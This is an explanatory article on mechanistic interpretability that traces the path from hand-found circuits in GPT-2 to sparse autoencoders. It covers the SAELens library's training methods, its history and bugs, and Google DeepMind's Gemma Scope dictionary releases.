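# SAELens, Neuronpedia and the shift of open interpretability tools toward sparse autoencoders

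## Circuits, features and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by taking it apart, roughly as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. Most of this research studies transformers, the networks behind language models such as GPT-2, Gemma and Claude. Until 2023 researchers mostly worked with the parts built into the transformer's design, its neurons and attention heads. Many have since turned to features, which are found by training a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. Two free tools helped spread this method: SAELens, a programming library for training and loading sparse autoencoders, and Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse their features. It is harder to say whether the tools changed what newcomers to the field study or made it easier to start, because that depends on what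 the work required before.

### Inside a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds a result back. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the tokens with the highest logits are the most likely to come next. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one place in the network for one token, such as the residual stream after layer 5 or the output of any single layer.

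Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several heads, which move information between tokens. Each head reads from the streams of earlier tokens, some more strongly than others, and writes into the stream of the current token. An MLP layer works on one token at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a model with 50 MLP layers, the neurons so far outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and they all write into the same stream.

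### A circuit found by hand

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a particular behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced one in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Their project gives a fair idea of how much work this takes.

Wang and colleagues first chose a behaviour narrow enough to score. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should write "Mary", the indirect object. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which studies the same task with sparse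 features, reports that the model's accuracy is about 80%. The figures need not conflict, since Wang and colleagues compared only the two names and ignored every other word the model might have preferred.

The team then paired each prompt with a second one that used the same template but three unrelated names, which kept the grammar and left no name as the obvious answer. With such a pair, one can swap activations between runs by feeding the model the original prompt but replacing one head's output with its output on the second prompt. If the logit difference falls sharply, the head was carrying information about the names. The team refined the swap so that it acted only along chosen routes through the network, a technique they called path patching. This separates a head's direct effects from its effects through other heads.

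The team worked backwards from the output. Patching identified three heads in layers 9 and 10 that directly raised the score of the correct name. These heads attended mostly to "Mary", and a further experiment showed that they copy whatever name they attend to. That name appeared among their top five outputs more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The team called them Name Mover Heads. It then used patching to find what directs the Name Movers' attention, and identified four heads in layers 7 and 8 that turn it away from the repeated name. Another round of patching found the heads that detect the repetition. Each class of heads required its own hypothesis and experiments, and the team skipped some of the checks it wanted for lack of time. The finished circuit had 26 heads in seven classes, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and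 output the other.

The team tested the circuit by ablation, which means removing a component to see what changes. Here they did it by fixing a head's output at its average value. With everything outside the circuit ablated, 87% of the logit difference remained. But ablating all the Name Movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the job. The team also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently, and found gaps as large as 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect. So the circuit performs much like the model on this task, but doesn't include everything the model can use for it. The circuit also yielded a prediction that held up. When the team repeated Mary's name in an extra sentence, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time.

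This work explained only one behaviour, on sentences from 15 templates, in a model that was small even for 2022. When the team initially looked at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they found heads with less clear-cut roles. They also did not study the MLP layers, although the model could not do the task when all of those after the first were ablated. A year earlier, Elhage and colleagues had acknowledged the same gap. They had had much less success with MLP layers than with attention, and much of the difficulty came from the neurons.

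### From neurons to directions

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher learns very little from seeing that such a neuron is active. The residual stream has no neurons. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the layers to match, and get a model that behaves identically, so there is little reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something.

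The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is any property of the input that the network encodes, whether or not a person could name it. Each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern across all the numbers of an activation, and these directions overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, since an active feature makes every feature whose direction overlaps with its own look slightly active too. If features are rare, they are seldom active together, so the benefit of representing more of them outweighs the interference.

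*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows this in a small network trained to compress five features x into two numbers, h = Wx, and recover them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which works with the same kind of model, also describes a middle range where the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some must overlap, but may still leave others out.

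It is less certain whether large models behave this way, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how far their results carry over to real networks. A polysemantic neuron also doesn't prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that perpendicular features produce polysemantic neurons too if their directions don't line up with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues found another way polysemantic neurons can arise. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and the text contains four equally common features. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for the first feature only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for the first two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that responds to two features. Bricken and colleagues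 had been trying to build networks whose neurons each represent one feature, but results like this persuaded them to give up and look for directions in ordinary networks instead.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions and only a few are active at once, every activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a long, unknown list. Recovering the list from many examples is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) solves it approximately, using little compute. SAEs are older than language models of this kind, and *Position* (2025) mentions early versions that learned edges from images of handwritten digits. Bricken and colleagues preferred SAEs to stronger methods partly because SAEs scale to billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might extract features that the network itself cannot access.

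An SAE has two steps. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation x̂:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are learned weight matrices, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is a function such as ReLU that sets many entries to zero. Each column of W_dec is one direction, and the columns together make up the dictionary. A dictionary feature is one of these directions together with its strength on each token. The dictionary's width is the number of features, usually many times the length of x. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. The error term, x − x̂, is the part of x that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Training balances keeping the error term small against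 keeping the number of active features low.

Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels, so a dictionary feature may or may not match a concept, a property that a person can name. Lieberum and colleagues call dictionary features "latents" to distinguish them from the features that the model is thought to have. Many other papers use "feature" for both, so readers have to work out which is meant.

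In a small example, the activation x has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The offsets are zero, σ is ReLU, and the rows of W_enc are the same three directions, so the encoder measures how far x points along each. If only the second feature is present on some token, with strength 2, then x = (−1, 1.73) and the encoder's three sums are −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, which leaves f = (0, 2, 0). The decoder then returns 2d₂, which is exactly x, even though three features share two dimensions.

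On the next token the first feature is present with strength 2 and the second with strength 1, so x = (1.5, 0.87). The sums are now 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The encoder misses the second feature because the first feature lowers the second sum by exactly as much as the second feature raises it. The decoder returns (1.5, 0), leaving an error term of (0, 0.87), half the length of the activation. This dictionary has a width of 3 and an L0 of 1 over the two tokens, while the true average is 1.5 features per token. Because the three directions add up to zero, strengths of (3, 2, 1) rebuild x as exactly as the true strengths (2, 1, 0), and only the preference for few active features picks out the true ones. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where directions can be much closer to perpendicular and features interfere less, but some error term remains.

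### The papers of autumn 2023

Two groups showed within weeks of each other that this works on language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained dictionaries mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. A training run took less than an hour on a single graphics card. They had GPT-4 describe each feature from texts that activate it, then had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict how strongly the feature would activate on other texts. A feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Individual scores were modest, with the first five features of one dictionary ranging from −0.11 to 0.57. On average, though, dictionary features scored clearly higher than single coordinates, random directions and the directions found by two standard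 statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. The lead shrank in deeper layers and had almost disappeared by the last one.

They also returned to the Mary and John task, but swapped dictionary features between paired prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues had swapped heads. They had to swap fewer dictionary features than principal components to bring the model's output equally close to the target. But the dictionaries lost a good deal of information. When the team replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

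Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied a simpler model more closely. They trained sparse autoencoders with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activations from the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of foreign languages, so a researcher looking only at neurons would have missed the feature.

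The team picked that example because it was easy to check. The best evidence about typical features comes from a blind comparison in which one team member scored 412 samples of features and neurons for how well he could explain them. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis, and the median feature sample scored 12, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. A single scorer from inside the project is weak evidence, but automated scoring by Claude, Anthropic's own language model, also favored the features. The team also trained a dictionary on a copy of the model with shuffled weights and could make little sense of the resulting features, apart from those for single tokens. This suggests that the original model's features reflect something it has learned, beyond patterns already present in the text. Replacing the real activations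 with the dictionary's output preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction.

Neither paper found a natural size for a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, in a dictionary of 512 features, three in one of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no clearly correct setting. Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose the dictionary size and the sparsity penalty, and both affect which features appear.

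The models in both papers were tiny, and Bricken and colleagues warned that the method might become very expensive on large ones. A dictionary 100 times as wide as a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters, and training it could cost more than training the original model. For small models the barrier was already falling. Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, replicated the core results on an open one-layer model and gave away two trained autoencoders, some rough training code and a tutorial. The main releases since then are these:

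- 2024: SAELens.
- March 2024: Neuronpedia, going by the date of its announcement in the references of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025).
- August 2024: Gemma Scope, from Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind.
- 2025: Gemma Scope 2, also from Google, as dated in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

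## Training a sparse autoencoder with SAELens

SAELens began as code that Joseph Bloom, a former computational biologist, wrote for his own project during the winter 2023-24 round of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a research training programme where Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy mentored him. In the introduction to the repository, then titled *MATS SAE Training*, he said he hadn't planned to share the code and was tidying it up because others had found it useful. On 2 February 2024 he released 12 dictionaries for GPT-2 small. He called the codebase "pretty crazy right now" in the accompanying post, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*.

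SAELens version 0.1.0 came out on 6 April 2024 and version 1.0.0 three weeks later, according to piwheels' *sae-lens*. The early changelog, which Safety CLI reproduces, includes a refactor of the training code and new unit tests from David Chanin, and a fix from Johnny Lin of Neuronpedia. By version 3, at the end of May, Chanin was maintaining the library with Bloom, and Curt Tigges and Anthony Duong later joined them. Chanin has done most of the recent work. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, describe him as the active developer of SAELens and the library as part of Decode, the organisation that also runs Neuronpedia.

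### A training run

*Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAELens training guide, uses a one-layer language model trained on short stories as its example. The user fills in a configuration that specifies the model, a set of texts, a hook point, the dictionary's width and the loss settings. One call then runs the whole training process. A hook point is a named place in the network where a tool can read or change activations. The names usually come from TransformerLens, a library that exposes a model's internals, so "blocks.0.hook_mlp_out" means the output of the first MLP layer.

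The texts come from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. SAELens can stream them, so training starts before the download finishes. In the example, the program runs the language model on 16 passages at a time, each 256 tokens long. One pass yields 4,096 activations of 1,024 numbers each. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

A training batch also holds 4,096 activations, so without mixing, each batch would come from just 16 passages. Nanda had passed on advice to keep tokens from the same passage in separate batches as far as possible. The program therefore collects activations in a buffer, shuffles them, and draws its batches from the mixture. For the GPT-2 dictionaries, Bloom used a buffer of about 500,000 tokens, or about 3,900 passages of 128 tokens each. The program refilled and reshuffled the buffer whenever it had used half.

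For each batch, the autoencoder encodes and decodes the activations, and the program computes the loss and adjusts the weights to lower it. The example repeats this for 30,000 steps, using 123 million tokens. The sparsity penalty rises gradually over the first 1,500 steps, because a full penalty at the start can permanently switch features off. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, falls over the last 6,000 steps.

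A training run can go badly without crashing, so the user has to watch the metrics. SAELens sends them to Weights & Biases, a service that plots training runs. They include L0, the mean squared error, the number of features that have stopped firing, and the variance explained, which is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces. It is also useful to check, as Cunningham and colleagues did, how much worse the language model predicts text when it runs on the reconstructed activations.

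Bloom also relied heavily on a histogram of how often each feature fires. In a good dictionary, most features fire on between one token in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Most features that fire on more than one token in 100 are impossible to interpret, but they improve reconstruction a great deal, which made some of his earlier runs look better than they were. A healthy histogram doesn't show that the features are useful. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of separate tests intended to measure this.

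After training, the user saves the weights together with the settings. Autoencoders published through SAELens include their settings, and the maintainers suggest copying these as a starting point because the library's defaults may not suit a real model. They have also found that autoencoders often train badly in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, but they don't know why.

### Memory or disk

With a buffer, the language model has to run during training, and again for every new choice of settings. Running it once and storing all the activations avoids this but takes much more space. Bloom trained each of his dictionaries on 300 million tokens, and an activation in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers. At 4 bytes per number, storing all the activations would have taken 0.92 terabytes per layer, or 11 terabytes for the 12 layers. His buffer needed about 1.5 gigabytes. In Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, an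 activation has 2,304 numbers, so 2 billion tokens would fill 18 terabytes for a single layer.

People have nevertheless used the storage route at Bloom's scale. *Training a Sparse Autoencoder in < 30 minutes on 16GB of VRAM* describes a dictionary of 24,576 features, the same width as his, trained on 300 million GPT-2 small activations kept in Amazon's cloud storage. At the reported speed of about 550 megabytes a second, reading 0.92 terabytes takes 28 minutes, so the transfer alone would take up nearly all of the half hour in the title. Storing activations makes sense for someone who wants to try many settings on the same data.

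Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov found in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* that the quality of a dictionary depends mainly on how many different activations it is trained on. Past a certain point, new ones add little, and reusing a stored buffer preserves both reconstruction and interpretability. They checked this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models with several kinds of autoencoder. If the result holds more widely, a user could save resources by storing a fraction of the activations and training on them repeatedly.

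The library from EleutherAI, an open research group, has few options and always computes activations on the fly. *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* says this lets the library scale to very large models without storing activations, but makes comparing settings slower. It describes SAELens, by contrast, as caching activations on disk. SAELens does so only if the user turns that option on, and in an ordinary run it also computes activations on the fly.

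A third library, *dictionary_learning* by Marks, Karvonen and Mueller, also trains from a buffer in memory. It reads activations through nnsight, a general tool for inspecting and changing a model's computations, while SAELens relies on TransformerLens. The choice between the two libraries depends partly on which of those tools a researcher already uses. SAELens can also train on ordinary Hugging Face models, but the user then has to look up the model's own names for its layers.

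### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

The classic sparse autoencoder, the kind in both papers of autumn 2023, uses ReLU and an L1 penalty. Write z for the encoder's sums, W_enc x + b_enc, and dᵢ for the direction of feature i. Then:

fᵢ = max(0, zᵢ)

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared length of the error term. The second adds up the strengths of all active features, and the user chooses λ to set how much sparsity matters. Current versions of SAELens always include ‖dᵢ‖, the length of feature i's direction. Without it, the autoencoder could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

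The user wants to limit L0, the number of active features, but this count doesn't change when a feature's strength changes slightly, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. The L1 penalty is a substitute that gradient descent can minimise, but it introduces a bias known as shrinkage. For example, if a single feature with a direction of length 1 is present at strength 2, and λ is 0.5, the autoencoder minimises (2 − f)² + 0.5f. The minimum is at f = 1.75, although f = 2 would reconstruct the activation perfectly. In general, the penalty lowers the strength of a lone feature by λ/2, and reduces a feature weaker than λ/2 to zero.

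Bloom's dictionaries showed signs of this. A commenter on his post noticed that the reconstructions were shorter than the original activations, and that the difference grew in later layers. The commenter suggested freezing the encoder after training and refitting the decoder. Gated autoencoders, which SAELens also supports, address the problem during training. They determine whether a feature is active separately from estimating its strength, and apply the penalty only to the first step.

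A suitable value of λ also depends on the code that uses it. Bloom set it to 0.00008, while the current SAELens example uses 5, more than 60,000 times as much. The models differ, but much of the gap probably comes from how the code scales the error. Bloom's code averaged the squared error over the 768 numbers of each activation and also normalised it. The dictionary_learning library at that time used the unsquared length of the error. If all activations double in size, that length and the L1 penalty both double, so their balance stays the same, whereas a squared error would quadruple. Someone who copies λ from one library to another can therefore end up with a dictionary that is far too dense or almost empty.

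### Setting the number of active features directly

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid the penalty by using TopK, an older method in which the user simply fixes the number of active features, k:

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ is among the k largest sums for that token, otherwise 0

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Nothing in this loss penalizes large feature strengths, so it avoids the shrinkage that L1 causes. But TopK gives every token the same number of features, however simple or complicated the token is. BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the B × k largest sums across a batch of B tokens. Suppose k is 2 and the batch has two tokens, one with sums of 5, 4 and 3 and the other with 2, 1 and 0.5. TopK keeps the two largest sums for each token, while BatchTopK keeps all three for the first token and only the 2 for the second. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* reports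 that the method reconstructs activations from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK does, and about as well as JumpReLU.

During use, this rule would make a token's features depend on the other tokens in the batch. SAELens therefore saves a BatchTopK dictionary in JumpReLU form, in which a feature is active whenever its sum exceeds a fixed threshold.

JumpReLU autoencoders learn such thresholds from the start, one for each feature:

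fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

Here ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features, so a feature adds the same penalty whether its strength is 1 or 10. This count gives no gradient, so the training code uses an approximate one, applied only when a sum falls close to its threshold. A setting called the bandwidth determines how close. If it is too small, few sums fall inside the window and the thresholds hardly move. SAELens's maintainers advise raising the bandwidth when L0 does not fall, and they recommend at least 2 billion training tokens for this version, which comes from Google DeepMind.

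SAELens also includes a variant from Anthropic that is a bit easier to train but has more settings. It replaces the count with a smooth curve. By default, a feature of strength f with a direction of length 1 adds tanh(4f) to the penalty, which is 0.38 at a strength of 0.1, 0.96 at 0.5, and close to 1 above that. The penalty therefore has a usable gradient for weak features and almost none for strong ones.

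### Matryoshka dictionaries and slower encoders

A sparsity rule can also distort which features an autoencoder learns. Suppose one feature represents words that begin with S and another represents the word "snake". Activating one feature on the token "snake" is sparser than activating two, so the "snake" feature may come to represent the initial S as well. The first feature then fails to activate on "snake", even though the word begins with S. Researchers call this feature absorption.

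Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the nested dolls, try to prevent it by requiring the early part of the dictionary to work on its own. In the example in the SAELens guide the widths are 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features only, the loss is:

Loss = ‖x − x̂₄₀₉₆‖² + ‖x − x̂₈₁₉₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₁₆₃₈₄‖²

SAELens combines this loss with the BatchTopK rule. The first 4,096 features have to reconstruct every activation as well as they can without the rest, which pushes them towards common, general patterns. More specific features come later in the dictionary. Training takes longer because each step involves several reconstructions. A narrow inner dictionary causes a different distortion called feature hedging, where a feature picks up parts of related concepts because the dictionary has no room to represent them separately. The maintainers rate Matryoshka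 autoencoders as the best architecture on many measures, but warn against making the inner levels very narrow.

All of these variants use a single pass of the encoder, which can miss features. In the earlier example with three directions in two dimensions, the encoder missed the second feature when the first was twice as strong. A matching pursuit autoencoder picks features one at a time and subtracts each from the activation before picking the next. On the same activation, (1.5, 0.87), it first picks d₁ with strength 1.5, which leaves (0, 0.87). It then picks d₂ with strength 0.75. The next pick would be d₁ again, and by default the search stops when a feature repeats. The resulting strengths, (1.5, 0.75, 0), are still below the true ones, (2, 1, 0), but both features are found and the error is half as large as before. A matching pursuit autoencoder can also be 10 to 100 times slower, so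 the maintainers recommend it only to people who study autoencoder designs. For ordinary use they suggest BatchTopK or JumpReLU. They now label the L1, Gated and TopK versions "legacy", although they still think L1 is a good place to start learning.

SAELens also includes SynthSAEBench, a set of 16,000 artificial features with known answers, for comparing such designs. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced it in April 2026 in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*.

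### Dead features

A dead feature is one that never fires. ReLU returns zero for any negative sum, and a small change to the weights doesn't change that output. If a feature's sum is negative on every token, its encoder weights therefore receive no gradient, and the feature usually stays dead for the rest of the run. It still takes as much compute as any other feature. A weaker sparsity penalty leaves fewer features dead but encourages dense ones, and Bloom described avoiding both as "a bit of an art form".

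His first remedy was resampling, or giving dead features new weights partway through training. The loss jumps each time and takes a while to settle, which makes runs longer. In January 2024 Anthropic published an alternative called ghost gradients. It adds a second loss term that treats dead features as if they were active and trains them to reconstruct the error term, which moves them towards whatever the dictionary is missing.

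Dead features are also easy to miscount. One researcher checked Bloom's dictionaries on a sample of 8,192 tokens. Bloom replied that this was far too few, because many features fire on fewer than one token in 1,000.

### The GPT-2 small dictionaries

Each of Bloom's 12 dictionaries has 768 × 32 = 24,576 features. The encoder and decoder matrices hold 18.9 million numbers each, and with the offsets this makes about 37.8 million parameters per dictionary. He used the L1 loss with ghost gradients, on text from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The dictionaries read the residual stream just before each layer, so the one for layer 0 sees only the token and its position. Some of his results, with the loss measured when the reconstruction replaces the real activation:

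| Before layer | Variance explained | L0 | Features alive | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.24 | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 25.75 | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 49.68 | 100% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71.10 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59.16 | 100% | 3.57 |
| Model without a dictionary | | | | 3.3 |

About 4,900 features in the first dictionary, a fifth of the total, were dead. The worst loss, 3.57, corresponds to a perplexity of 36, compared with 27 for the unchanged model. Bloom called his reconstruction scores "pretty good". A commenter objected that a loss gap of about 0.3 is roughly what separates Pythia-410M from Pythia-2.8B, a model almost seven times as large, and that the table covers only one dictionary at a time. A second commenter guessed that something like this was true, but pointed out that the two sets of figures come from different texts and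 tokenisers, so they can't be compared directly. Bloom welcomed the comparison. He had also seen errors from early layers spread to later ones, and he proposed "pretty good as compared to our previous results" as a fairer claim.

Another researcher could not reproduce the losses and found much worse ones on layers 1 and 7. Over several exchanges, he and Bloom ruled out explanations such as different hook points, different text, padding tokens and the handling of the decoder's offset. The cause was passage length. Bloom had trained and tested on passages of 128 tokens, and the other researcher had used longer ones. With 128 tokens, he got Bloom's results. Beyond that length the reconstructions deteriorated quickly, probably because GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the text and the dictionaries had not been trained on the later positions. Both sets of numbers were correct,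 but anyone who applied the dictionaries to longer texts would have got much worse reconstructions than the table indicated.

Bloom's code had a more basic error in its ghost gradients, the extra loss term meant to revive dead features. For a dead feature, this term should use exp(z) in place of ReLU. At z = −2 that gives 0.14, and the value changes whenever z does, so the encoder can learn from it. The code instead computed exp(ReLU(z)). Because ReLU(z) is always 0 for a dead feature, the result was always 1, and the encoder weights received no gradient from the term.

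Someone pointed out the error within a day of the post, but by then Bloom had credited ghost gradients with much of his progress. A week earlier, training a dictionary of 50,000 features on 1 billion tokens had taken him 20 hours and cost perhaps $10. Training 25,000 features on 300 million tokens now took 3 hours, with similar results. Half the features and three tenths of the tokens make about 6.7 times less work, which matches the saving in time. The runs were faster because they were smaller, and Bloom had thought ghost gradients allowed them to be smaller by keeping more features alive.

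His follow-up experiments showed that reducing the number of features lowers the number of dead ones by itself. He had made that reduction just when he believed ghost gradients had started to work, which hid the bug. A correct version of ghost gradients did reduce dead features further. The dictionaries were still usable, and Lin had already put thousands of their features on Neuronpedia. The loss, L0 and share of live features in the table all look like those of a run without the bug, which was found only when someone read the code.

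### Version 6

SAELens accumulated options for each new training method researchers tried. Version 6, released on 14 July 2025 after almost three months of previews, removed many of them. The maintainers explain in the migration guide that so many options had become confusing and daunting for new users. Each kind of autoencoder now has its own class with its own settings, so a TopK configuration no longer includes an L1 coefficient, which would have no effect.

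The maintainers also separated the code that trains autoencoders from the code that runs language models. Sparse autoencoders can be trained on activations from any network, but people who wanted to use them on other models had been adapting the code themselves. For example, *saev*, a library for vision models, started as a fork of a fork of Bloom's repository. With version 6, users can supply their own activations and use the library's training code unchanged.

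Little changed for most users, who load dictionaries and never train one. The loading function now returns only the dictionary, whereas it used to also return the dictionary's settings and a record of how often each feature fires. Old code still runs but gives a warning. People with training scripts had to move the autoencoder's settings into one nested section and the logging settings into another, and delete the options that no longer exist. One of those was the expansion factor, so a script in Bloom's style that set the width to 32 times the activation size now has to specify the width itself, 24,576.

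SAELens also removed ghost gradients, normalisation of the error, and the option to start the decoder's offset at the geometric median of the activations. Bloom used all three in February 2024, so repeating his training exactly requires an old version of the library or custom code. His trained dictionaries are still available.

The changes to the JumpReLU defaults were easier to miss. The bandwidth rose from 0.001 to 0.05, and the starting threshold from 0.001 to 0.01, to make the thresholds respond more readily during training. A user who had relied on the old defaults would get a different dictionary from the same settings. Loading also needed fixes. SAELens' *Releases* (2025) lists one dated 26 September, ten weeks after the launch, that makes the library convert old TopK dictionaries properly. Another, from 10 October, corrects the project's tutorial notebooks, which still used the old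 location of the setting that controls whether a start marker goes before each text.

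## Gemma Scope and other released dictionaries

Most people who use SAELens load dictionaries that someone else trained. Bloom's 12 dictionaries for GPT-2 small cover one place in each layer, at one width and one level of sparsity, which is enough for browsing features in the residual stream. Tracing a circuit also requires dictionaries for the attention and MLP layers, and every new language model needs a new set. Since 2024, several groups have trained such sets and released them for free. The largest are Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, both from Google DeepMind.

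### The cost of a full set

Activations differ between layers and between sites within a layer, such as the MLP output, so each combination of layer and site needs its own dictionary. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, has 42 layers, and covering three sites in each takes 126 dictionaries. Because nobody has found a natural size for a dictionary, a useful set also offers a choice of widths and sparsity levels (L0). Two widths and five sparsity levels for each combination raise the total to 1,260.

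Lieberum and colleagues' figures for Gemma Scope allow a rough estimate of the computing time. For a dictionary of 131,072 features, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. At that rate, 8 billion activations take about a day. One such dictionary for each of the 126 places would take the same chips about four months, and five per place, at different levels of sparsity, would take nearly two years.

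The activations also take up a lot of disk space, about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes) for 8 billion of them from one site in Gemma 2 9B. Those from all the layers and sites of the 2B and 9B models take up about 17 pebibytes, roughly 170 times as much. Lieberum and colleagues stored them anyway because they calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They would compute activations on the fly only if disk space or reading speed were limited, or if they knew the best settings in advance.

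Reading stored activations fast enough was a problem even for DeepMind. Training one dictionary on the 9B model at full speed requires more than 1 gibibyte of data per second, about twice what the half-hour GPT-2 run got from Amazon's cloud storage. The team set up servers that each read part of the data and passed it to several training jobs at once. Dictionaries that differ only in width or sparsity could then share the work of running the model, storing its activations and reading them back. A researcher who trains only one dictionary can't spread this work across several.

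### Gemma Scope

Lieberum and colleagues announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024 and published the paper in August. The main dictionaries use JumpReLU and cover three sites per layer: the combined output of the attention heads, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP. Their widths range from 2^14 (16,384) to 2^20 (about a million) features.

| Gemma 2 model | Widths at every layer and all three sites | Further widths, residual stream only |
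|---|---|---|
| 2B base (26 layers) | 2^14, 2^16 | 2^15, 2^17, 2^18 and 2^19 at layer 12; 2^20 at layers 5, 12 and 19 |
| 9B base (42 layers) | 2^14, 2^17 | 2^15, 2^16, 2^18 and 2^19 at layer 20; 2^20 at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| 27B base (46 layers) | none | 2^17 at layers 10, 22 and 34 |
| 9B chat (42 layers) | none | 2^14 and 2^17 at layers 9, 20 and 31 |

The team trained the dictionaries of width 2^14 on 4 billion tokens each, those of width 2^20 on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. The middle column of the table alone contains 408 combinations of layer, site and width. Each combination comes in several sparsity levels, so the release has more than 2,000 dictionaries. The main set has more than 30 million features, though many probably overlap. For the 2B model, the team also trained one set of transcoders, which reproduce what an MLP layer computes.

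In the paper, Lieberum and colleagues report using over 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The figure in the announcement is about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute used to generate labels for that model's training. The two figures are compatible if Gemma 2 9B took about a third more compute than GPT-3. The team saved about 20 PiB of activations in total. Bloom's 12 dictionaries processed a total of 3.6 billion activations, while Gemma Scope's 408 main combinations required about 2.4 trillion for a single sparsity level.

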